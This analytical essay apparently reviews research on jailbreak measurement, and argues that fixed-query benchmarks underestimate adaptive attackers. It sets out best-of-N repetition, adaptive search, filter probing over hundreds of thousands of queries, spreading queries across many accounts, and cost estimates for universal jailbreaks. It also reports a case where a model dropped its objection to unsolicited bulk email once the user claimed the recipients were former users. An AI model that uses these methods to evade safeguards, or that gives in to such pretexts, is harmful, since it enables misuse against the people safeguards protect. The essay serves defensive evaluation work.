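| Jain and colleagues, one round and 15 | models, scenarios, runs | tries, sight of earlier rounds | 0–1% | 7.9–16.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, 15 tries each | models, scenarios, tries | sight of earlier rounds | 0 of 36 | 13 of 36 |
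| Conley and Chang, Gemini 3 Pro | model | prompts, turns | 18% | 73% |
| Conley and Chang, Nova Lite | model | prompts, turns | 64% | 29% |
| Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | model, requests | plain request or old jailbreak | 0% plain, 100% with the jailbreak | nothing left to gain |

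## Measuring the gap

Most of the paired experiments gave the adaptive and fixed-query attackers different budgets, so they can't separate the benefit of reading the target's replies from the benefit of more attempts or a better prompt.

Let B be a benchmark's score, F\*(q) the highest success rate that any fixed list of q queries per request could reach, and A\*(q) the highest that any adaptive attacker could reach with the same q queries. Then

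benchmark shortfall = A\*(q) − B

gain from adaptivity = A\*(q) − F\*(q).

Both definitions must specify what the attacker knows at the start. An attacker who already knew which prompt breaks a particular model could write a list containing only that prompt, and adapting would add nothing. Cryptographers avoid this problem by drawing the key at random, so the success rate is an average over many keys that the attacker can't tell apart beforehand. For language models, the equivalent is to average over the models the attacker might be facing, given what he knows before his first query.

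### What a real attack can bound

A real red team reaches some success rate A, which can't exceed A\*(q). If it uses the benchmark's requests and judge, the shortfall is therefore at least A − B. For example, if the benchmark success rate is 5% and a red team with 100 queries per request reaches 40%, the shortfall at that budget is at least 35 percentage points. It is at most 95 points, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

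The gain from adaptivity is harder to estimate because testers don't know F\*(q) either. They know only the success rate F of the list they have, and a better list may exist. Suppose their list reaches 10% and the red team reaches 40%. If the best list would reach 35% and the best adaptive attacker 45%, the gain is 10 points. If the best list would reach 12% and the best adaptive attacker 90%, the gain is 78 points. The gain can therefore be smaller or larger than the measured difference of 30 points. It can't exceed 100% − F, however, which is 90 points here and would be zero if one old jailbreak already worked on every request.

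If the judge makes no mistakes and the benchmark allows b queries per request, with b no larger than q, the shortfall splits into three parts:

A\*(q) − B = [A\*(q) − F\*(q)] + [F\*(q) − F\*(b)] + [F\*(b) − B].

The shortfall between a fixed benchmark's score and the best adaptive attacker's score is the sum of three gains, which come from adaptivity, a longer list of prompts and a better list of the benchmark's own length. In a hypothetical example, a benchmark that sends one prompt per request scores 5%, the best single prompts score 15%, the best lists of 100 prompts score 35% and the best adaptive attacker scores 60%. The shortfall is 55 points, of which 25 come from adaptivity, 20 from the longer list and 10 from the better list of the same length.

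The minimum for the shortfall also depends on how well the testers have estimated A. If ten attackers each have a true success rate of 20%, and each independently attempts 100 requests, the highest score will average about 26%. Testers who report only the top scorer should run that attacker again before using its score.

### Fifty tries at 2%

Suppose a benchmark makes one try at each request and reports a success rate of 2%. If every request has the same 2% chance on every independent try, then after 50 tries an attacker will have succeeded on

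1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 63.6%

of them without adapting at all. But 2% of the requests might always succeed and the rest never. The benchmark would still report 2%, and 50 tries would also give 2%. Other mixtures fall in between:

| Chance of success per try | Score after 1 try | Score after 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 63.6% |
| 4% on half the requests, 0 on the rest | 2% | 43.5% |
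| 20% on a tenth of the requests, 0 on the rest | 2% | 10.0% |
| 100% on 2% of the requests, 0 on the rest | 2% | 2% |

The first and last rows are the extremes for an average of 2%. A more uneven spread with the same average lowers the result, because extra tries add nothing once a request has succeeded.

Gray Swan's tracker, for example, currently reports a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt on its chemical-weapons test. Fifty independent attempts per request, drawn in the same way, could succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to 50.6% of requests. To narrow this range, a tester has to make several attempts at each request and publish the results for each request.

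Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more as the settings became more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from almost zero to a small value, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

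### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. They liken a failure here to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. The second is measurement validity, which requires the requests and the judge to capture what the tester means by harm and success.

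A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B measured success differently for each, so the two success rates are not comparable. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the gradient method GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the best, whereas GCG ran its search and then drew one answer. If each answer to a request had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 answers would succeed about 98% of the time.

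Repeating a request unchanged can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, according to their judge. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Anyone who credits an attack's success to adaptation should at least show that it beats repetition at the same budget.

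Some of those 160 requests weren't very harmful, which is a failure of validity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered.

Even a shared judge can make two equally safe models look different. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge correctly identifies 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first model, but identifies 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

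The same problem can arise between two attacks on one model. Attacks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may make the model ramble, and some judges mistake rambling for compliance. So A − B is a reliable minimum for the shortfall only if someone has checked the judge's errors separately on the benchmark's prompts and the red team's. When Nguyen and colleagues tested plain requests repeated a hundred times, their two automatic judges reported that 50% and 100% of requests had succeeded. They estimated from an informal manual review that 42% really had.

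### The curve of repeated tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* made repetition into an attack in its own right. The attacker alters a request at random, sends it, and does so up to N times. No alteration depends on an earlier reply, so this is a fixed-list attack, even if the attacker stops at the first success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that success rates on many models followed a power law,

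−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

with a and b fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in N then multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. If 10 tries succeed on 10% of requests and 100 tries on 25%, the law predicts about 43% for 1,000 tries and 61% for 10,000. The fitted curves allowed the researchers to forecast the attack's success from a tenth of the samples.

A power law is puzzling here, because the chance of failure on a single request should shrink exponentially with repeated tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower decline to differences between requests. If the set includes enough requests with very small p, they make up most of the remaining failures as N grows.

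Suppose the requests have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that survives N tries is then exactly 1/(N + 1), or 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every request instead had p = 0.5, only 0.2% would survive nine tries. The rising curve can make it look as if the attacker is learning, even though the attacker in this example does not learn between tries.

More recently, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates don't follow a clean power law. Another team had reported that the curve turns exponential at large N, which *Escaping Alignment* finds consistent with the limited size of the datasets. A set of 100 requests has a hardest one, and once N is large enough that even that request might succeed, the remaining failures decrease exponentially.

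*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found two groups of requests, one that succeeded on nearly every try and one that rarely did. A large share of requests never succeeded in 100 tries. To extrapolate beyond 100 tries, the researchers used a model with a smooth distribution of p, the chance that a request succeeds on a given try. The fit was poor even after they added a separate group with p = 0.

The requests that have never succeeded make extrapolation risky. Suppose 20 of 100 requests have failed on all 100 tries. If they can never succeed, the success rate will stay at 80% however long the attacker continues. If each has a 0.1% chance per try, about 12 of them will succeed within another 900 tries, bringing the rate to 92%. The first 100 tries would look much the same in both cases.

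### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may care more about the worst prompt among a million than about the average prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test to predict how bad that worst prompt will be. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance p that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. In most of their experiments, they compute it from the model's probabilities for a specified output, which lets them measure chances far too small to observe by sampling.

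They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the worst prompts this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁸ tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and on the fitted line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in ten.

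Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method did so 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both the average error and the share within a factor of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

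The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and in the misuse tests Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt. The method can therefore estimate what happens when a fixed list is extended with more prompts of the same kind. An adaptive attacker changes the distribution with every reply he reads, so the fitted line can't predict his eventual results.

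### Time to the first jailbreak

When every system eventually fails, a success rate with no time limit can't show whether systems have become harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported a 100% success rate across all systems, but the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

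Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, turn time into a formal measure. Their automated attacker, STING, divides a harmful task into stages and pursues them in conversation with an AI agent, adapting each message to the last reply. It may try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten turns each. Let Dis(s) be the share of tasks on which one of the first s plans has succeeded. They summarise the whole curve as

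RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10),

which stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Suppose an attacker eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against each of two agents. If all the successes come with the first plan, the RMJD is 6. If they all come with the tenth, it is 0.6.

On the model Qwen3-Next, a single prompt got an average task-completion score of 35.1 out of 100. STING got 67.8 with five plans and 72.7 with ten. X-Teaming, an adaptive attack designed for chatbots, got 27.0 with five plans, less than the single prompt. A tester who used only X-Teaming might have concluded that adaptive attackers posed no extra risk.

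The discovery curve still doesn't separate the effect of repeated tries from the effect of adaptation. Talokar and colleagues used the same plans in all seven languages they tested, so STING seems to adapt within each plan, and the curve across plans mostly reflects repeated tries.

The hazard, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds on a task on which all earlier plans have failed, might help show whether the attacker is learning. Without learning, the average hazard tends to fall, because the easy tasks drop out first. If half the tasks have a 50% chance per plan and half a 1% chance, the hazard falls from about 26% on the first plan to 4% on the fifth. A rising hazard would therefore suggest that the attacker is learning, unless he tried the best plans last, but a falling hazard wouldn't rule learning out.

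### The price of a universal jailbreak

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

Their imagined attacker is frugal. He tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and only then pays for a full test on about 100. They also discount near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten separate tricks. These are the results from July 2026:

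| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

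The dollar figures depend heavily on the method. An attacker who skipped the eight-request screen would pay $719 instead of $102 for a chemical-weapons jailbreak on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattacks on the same model, compared with $206 in the technical report. The lower figure may come from dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, a simpler calculation that the report also describes. The ranking of the models, however, stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

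"Over $14,200" means that the search found nothing. Timm and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, but their reasoning supports only a lower limit on the average cost. If working combinations were as common as that limit allows, an attacker searching at random would have about a 39% chance of finding one for half the average cost. The figure is also the same for all four models, even though their prices differ, so it can't be used to rank the ones that the search failed to break.

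The judge's errors may also have concealed some universal jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold. To average 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests.

The leaderboard's prices are for fixed-list attacks, because methods that search against the live target cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to level off. The prices may therefore be least informative about adaptive attackers for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that look safest.

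### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin measure, in bits, how much information each reply leaks to an attacker. Across seven models, the number of queries their adaptive attacks needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to this leakage, so doubling the leakage roughly halved the queries. Their fixed attacks showed no such relationship. One would expect this if only the adaptive attacks used the leaked information, though the two kinds of attack also searched differently.

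Their general formula fails for a one-bit secret, but a version for larger secrets is sound. To identify one of K equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most ε, the replies must together supply at least

(1 − ε) log₂K − 1 bits.

For a threshold between 1 and 1,024 and an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs at least 8.9 bits of information. A yes-or-no reply supplies at most one bit, so the attack takes at least nine queries, and binary search takes ten. The same calculation gives a minimum of nine guesses for a password with 1,024 possibilities, but 99% success takes more than a thousand. The formula rules out very fast attacks but doesn't show whether an attack close to the limit exists.

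The leakage from a real language model is uncertain, so Kaneko and Baldwin train a neural network to estimate it, using methods designed to give a lower bound. If the true leakage is higher than the estimate, an attacker may need fewer queries than the calculated minimum, and a provider that bases its rate limit on that minimum may allow too many.

### An experiment that would isolate adaptivity

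The equal-budget experiment by Jain and colleagues came closest to measuring what feedback is worth, but it hid the control group's own earlier prompts as well as the replies. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the replies that the attacker reads are answers to his own prompts:

1. Fix the target, the requests, the attacking model, the judge and a budget of, say, 50 queries per request. Start a new conversation for every query, so that the target can't react to earlier ones.
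2. Run the attacker with real feedback. Let it use all 50 queries even if it succeeds early, so that every run leaves a complete record.
3. Run the same attacker again with the same instructions and a full view of its own earlier prompts. After each prompt, show it the reply from the same round of a different run.
4. Have the judge score the target's real answers in both groups without knowing which group they came from. Count a request as broken if any of its 50 answers succeeds.

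Psychologists call the second group a yoked control. It gets the same number of tries and the same amount of text to read as the first, but the text contains no information about how its own prompts performed.

What the experiment measures depends on which run supplies the borrowed replies. If they come from the same target but a different request, the control group can still learn how this target tends to refuse. The difference between the groups is then the value of seeing replies about the request being tested, much like the step from a lunchtime attack to a fully adaptive one. If the replies come from another model, the control group learns nothing specific to the target, and the difference includes everything the target's own replies reveal.

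Borrowed replies may also confuse the attacker, because they won't always fit what it has just written. If confusion makes it do worse than it would with no feedback, the experiment will exaggerate the value of real replies. A third group should therefore write all 50 prompts in advance, with instructions to make them as varied as possible. The experiment could also show every group only a label, such as "refused" or "partly complied", since a borrowed label looks less out of place than a borrowed paragraph.

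Using the same requests in each group makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that out of 200 requests, the attacker with real feedback succeeds on 30 that the control fails on, and the control succeeds on 12 that the attacker with feedback fails on. The net gain is 18 requests, or nine percentage points. If feedback made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

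This would directly measure how much one attacker gains from reading the replies, and testers could repeat it with stronger attacking models to see whether that gain grows. It would still not be A\*(q) − F\*(q), because a cleverer attacker might make better use of the replies and a better list might make them unnecessary.

### Zero successes in 300 tries

Testers of a well-defended model often find nothing. A common shortcut, the rule of three, says that zero successes in n independent tries puts a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate. For 300 tries, the limit is 1%. (The usual two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports 3.6% for a test with no successes, which matches 0 out of 100, where the rule of three gives 3%.)

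What the limit applies to depends on how the tester used the 300 tries:

| Arrangement | What the zero limits | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt sent 300 times | that prompt's chance of success per try | 1% |
| 300 random requests, one try each | the average chance per try | 1% |
| Three random requests, 100 tries each | the share of requests that succeed within 100 tries | 63% |
| One adaptive run of 300 queries | the chance that another such run succeeds | 95% |

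Even a limit of 1% per try allows frequent success over many tries. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success, someone who sends it another 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who initially considered every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 300 failures, see about a 50% chance of a success in the next 300 tries. With 300 different requests and an average chance of 1% per try, making 50 tries at each request could produce at least one success on up to 39% of the requests.

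The limit rises further when the judge misses real successes. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of them, which would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.3%.

The last row has the weakest limit because the queries in an adaptive run depend on one another, so a run of 300 queries counts as one trial. To establish a 1% limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate, a tester would need about 300 independent runs on randomly chosen requests, and the attacker would have to fail in all of them. At 300 queries per run, that is 90,000 queries, and the limit would apply only to that attacker.

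## The argument for underestimation, premise by premise

Most of the experiments so far point the same way, and a short argument explains why:

1. Attackers can send a deployed model many queries and read the answers.
2. The answers help them choose better queries.
3. The attacks they find this way aren't in the benchmark suite.
4. People read the suite's score as an estimate of what an attacker can get.

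So the score is too low.

The argument doesn't show how much fixed-query testing underestimates the danger. It also assumes a competent judge, since a suite can overstate the danger if it counts enough jailbreaks that yield no useful harmful content as successes. There are serious objections to all four premises.

### Bans, limits and new accounts

The claim that attackers can send many queries fits a red team better than a customer. A provider can limit how fast an account sends requests and close it for misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company looks for patterns of violations, warns users or terminates their accounts, and blocks fraudulent sign-ups. The company also summarises each account's activity to find misuse that looks harmless one message at a time.

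These measures matter most for attacks that need many queries. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each query. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The institute used accounts exempt from bans and notes that ordinary accounts would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

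An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but the provider can look across accounts too. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different users. When enough weak signs of misuse accumulate in a group, a language model reviews them together. The researchers hid simulated cyberattack campaigns among 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns while refusing a request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate.

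Six red-teamers then attacked the system for two months under 1,159 user IDs. Those who used jailbreaks kept sending variants of the same attack after switching IDs, which helped the monitor catch them. An adaptive search produces many such variants, so this kind of monitoring should work better against it than against someone who sends one copied prompt.

False alarms interrupt honest users. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and on a real service harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.

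Bans may not last long either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days. It also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. A hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which mixed their traffic with that of the keys' owners.

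At its peak, the operation attributed to Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take about five hours. But that operation's requests looked like normal use, because it was collecting Claude's answers to tasks such as software engineering. A jailbreak search of the same size would constantly set off the filters and be much easier to notice.

Some attackers need few queries of their own. They can practise on open-weight models, where there is no provider to ban them, although attacks often transfer poorly to other models. They can also pay for someone else's jailbreak. Google describes underground services that present themselves as independent models but run on jailbroken commercial ones.

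Limits and bans therefore reduce an attacker's query budget, but not to zero. The relevant shortfall is the one at the number of queries an attacker can make before the provider stops him. That number is much smaller for a bored teenager than for a company with thousands of fake accounts.

### What a refusal gives away

Even an attacker with plenty of queries gains little from adapting if the replies are uninformative. A provider can send the same stock refusal whatever triggered it, which brings the chatbot closer to the password oracle. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 requests. If the attacker can see only whether each request got through, each reply gives him about 0.08 bits of information on average. If the filter blocked half the requests, each reply would give him one bit. The UK institute's attack worked with this kind of signal, but it took hundreds of thousands of queries.

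Honest users get the same stock refusal, and they may have good reason to want a more informative one. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 17.9% on advanced biology questions, which rose to 21.5% after the company retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks. A student whose question is wrongly refused can't tell from the reply whether to rephrase it, give more context or look elsewhere.

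To hide even whether a request got through, a provider would have to copy the TLS remedy for padding attacks, which is to continue as if nothing were wrong. A chatbot would do this by giving plausible but useless answers to blocked requests. A student whose request was blocked would then get a wrong answer and might believe it.

Anthropic reduces the burden on specialists by vetting some customers and exempting them from the classifiers. By September 2026, it had concluded that such programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. With exemptions in place, a provider can keep its refusals terse for everyone else, though an attacker can still try to steal an exempt customer's key.

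A refusal can also be useful to someone who isn't trying to find a better prompt. After the bans in May, the developer of the virologists' platform changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and no wording of the refusal would have prevented that.

There is good evidence that answers help attackers against current defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that guards that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. Extra tries may explain part of that difference, but Jain and colleagues' equal-budget experiment suggests that feedback helps too.

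### Fresh attacks and fast patches

A suite's maintainers can add recent attacks, and developers can patch their systems against them. If both groups act quickly enough, new attacks won't stay outside the suite or keep working for long.

Patching can be very fast. *Rapid Response* (2024) found that two methods cut attack success rates more than 15-fold when given one example of each attack strategy. One method, which searches for patterns in the text, did markedly worse on variants of those attacks. Refusals of harmless queries also generally rose.

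Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days. It expected to fix many vulnerabilities within 1 to 10 days, and to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness. Such attacks do occur. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched some of the flaws that government testers had found and restructured its safeguards because of another.

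To see whether patches would stop later attacks, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its first classifier bounty and split them by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This suggests that a suite refreshed with recent attacks can represent the next few weeks' attacks quite well, provided attackers don't change their methods much. But the people who wrote the later prompts had never faced the retrained classifier, so the 0.53% is a fixed-list score. It doesn't measure how often they would have succeeded if they had been able to adapt to the patch.

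In the same report, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to make a test set of 10,000 examples, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Red-teamers still found several methods that the test set had missed and that extracted information the classifiers were meant to block, though usually in a degraded form. If a developer patches every attack it hears about and then adds it to the suite, the measured attack success rate will stay near zero however many new attacks people find.

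Patching also depends on someone reporting the attack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks.

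*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) borrows a lesson from computer security, which is that defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks cost much less than new defences. Time matters in a similar way. Suppose it takes attackers d days after each fix to find the next jailbreak, and the developer, who learns of it immediately, takes f days to fix it. The system is then open for a share f/(d + f) of the time:

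| Time to find the next jailbreak | Open if a fix takes 1 day | Open if a fix takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33% | 83% |
| 9 days | 10% | 53% |
| 90 days | 1% | 10% |

In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This requires a gap between each fix and the next jailbreak of at least four to nine days if a fix takes one day, or 40 to 90 days if it takes ten. The four people who answered every question in the company's public demo needed 50 hours of work on average, or about six working days. In more recent tests, Anthropic's tool Anvil took one or two days. An attacker with a tool that good could keep the system jailbroken a third of the time even if every fix took only a day, and longer if the attacker kept the jailbreaks secret.

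### A regression test or a security estimate

A benchmark's maker may not have intended its score to estimate how often an attacker can succeed. In 2025, Anthropic needed to know whether its new classifiers were at least as robust as an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. It ran both on saved attacks from a bug bounty. The failure rate was 6.9% for the earlier system and 1.7% for the new one. For this comparison, it doesn't matter that a determined attacker would succeed more than 1.7% of the time.

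This fairly defends the people who use benchmarks this way, but many developers have used fixed tests to make claims about security. Nasr and colleagues name Meta's Llama team and xAI among those who evaluated defences on existing collections of attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues add that, in their experience, when the only evidence for a defence is that almost no attack in a public benchmark succeeds against it, a new attack will often break it with little trouble.

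Readers can also mistake a regression test for a security estimate even if its maker never presents it as one. Someone who sees "1.7%" beside a product's name will probably take it as the chance that an attack succeeds. The underestimate then comes from the reader's interpretation. The maker could prevent much of this misreading by stating which attacks the test included and whether anyone had adapted them to the system.

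### Copyists and capable attackers

Another objection is that although a skilled adaptive attacker would do better than the suite, probably few real attackers are like that. If most misusers copy a known jailbreak and give up when it fails, a suite of replayed jailbreaks is the more realistic test.

Anthropic's planning in 2025 gave this view some support. The company considered publicly known universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It thought someone planning such a weapon was unlikely to find a highly effective jailbreak well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did.

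Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured copying directly in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024. Players defended accounts guarded by a language model, attacked each other's accounts, and could read every attack on their own. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their defences. They used only 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Players rarely reused attacks that had almost worked.

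In 23.2% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker used a text they had previously received. The true share of copied attacks could be higher, because players may have copied other texts from outside the game, or lower, because someone may have thought of a text independently after receiving it. Players of a game that rewards inventive attacks may also differ a good deal from criminals.

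In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, analysed logs of prompts that malicious users of AI had left behind. Most users claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks. Some users split the work into harmless-looking pieces, and one switched to an uncensored model after another model refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes actors who use different models at different stages of an operation.

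Their technical skill ranged from novice to advanced. They used simple ways around refusals, but some of them adapted. One was building a system for sending bulk email when the model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service. He first disputed this on legal grounds, but the model maintained its objection. When he then claimed that the recipients were his own former users, the model dropped it. That claim addressed the specific reason for the objection, which a prewritten list of prompts could have done only by luck. A multi-turn test in which the attacker uses only plain arguments and doesn't give up would represent this man better than a suite of ingenious jailbreaks.

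Other attackers search for jailbreaks more systematically. Anthropic describes a case in which a rival AI lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation. The first stage may have been a fixed list, but the list was far longer than most benchmarks, and the lab used the results to decide what to send next. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that forum users are also moving past static prompts, though Bitsight, as a security company, has an interest in such findings.

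We can't tell from this evidence what proportion of attackers are copyists and what proportion are adaptive. Anthropic warns that it chose its cases because they were notable or novel. Talos could study only people who carelessly left their logs where others could find them, so its sample probably underrepresents careful attackers.

Some of the people in Anthropic's report didn't need a jailbreak. Two researchers worked on toxins largely unimpeded because the company had designed its classifier to stop novices from building known weapons, and because the researchers' work on new compounds could also lead to medicines. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Neither a replayed suite nor an adaptive jailbreaker would reveal much about this kind of use.

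Computer security specialists have traditionally assumed that the attacker is capable and knows how the system works. Nasr and colleagues trace this assumption to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and they also assume the attacker has ample computing power. Anthropic largely followed this approach with its government testers, giving them documentation of its safeguards, live classifier scores and unprotected models on which to develop attacks before moving on to protected ones. Few real attackers have this much access, so a success under these conditions may greatly overstate what they could do. But a defence that survives such testing doesn't depend on attackers being ignorant of its design or sticking to simple tricks.

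The attacker to plan for depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a well-patched model. Of these, 990 replay known jailbreaks, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and ten adapt their attacks, each with a 40% chance. On average, about one of the 990 and four of the ten succeed. Testing with only the known jailbreaks would give a success rate of 0.1%, while the true rate across all 1,000 people is 0.5%. The difference hardly matters if the harm is spam, but it matters if the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands, because the test misses four of the five people expected to succeed.

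If one of the four publishes or sells what he found, the 990 copyists can use it until the developer patches it, and the replayed suite will underestimate them too during that time.
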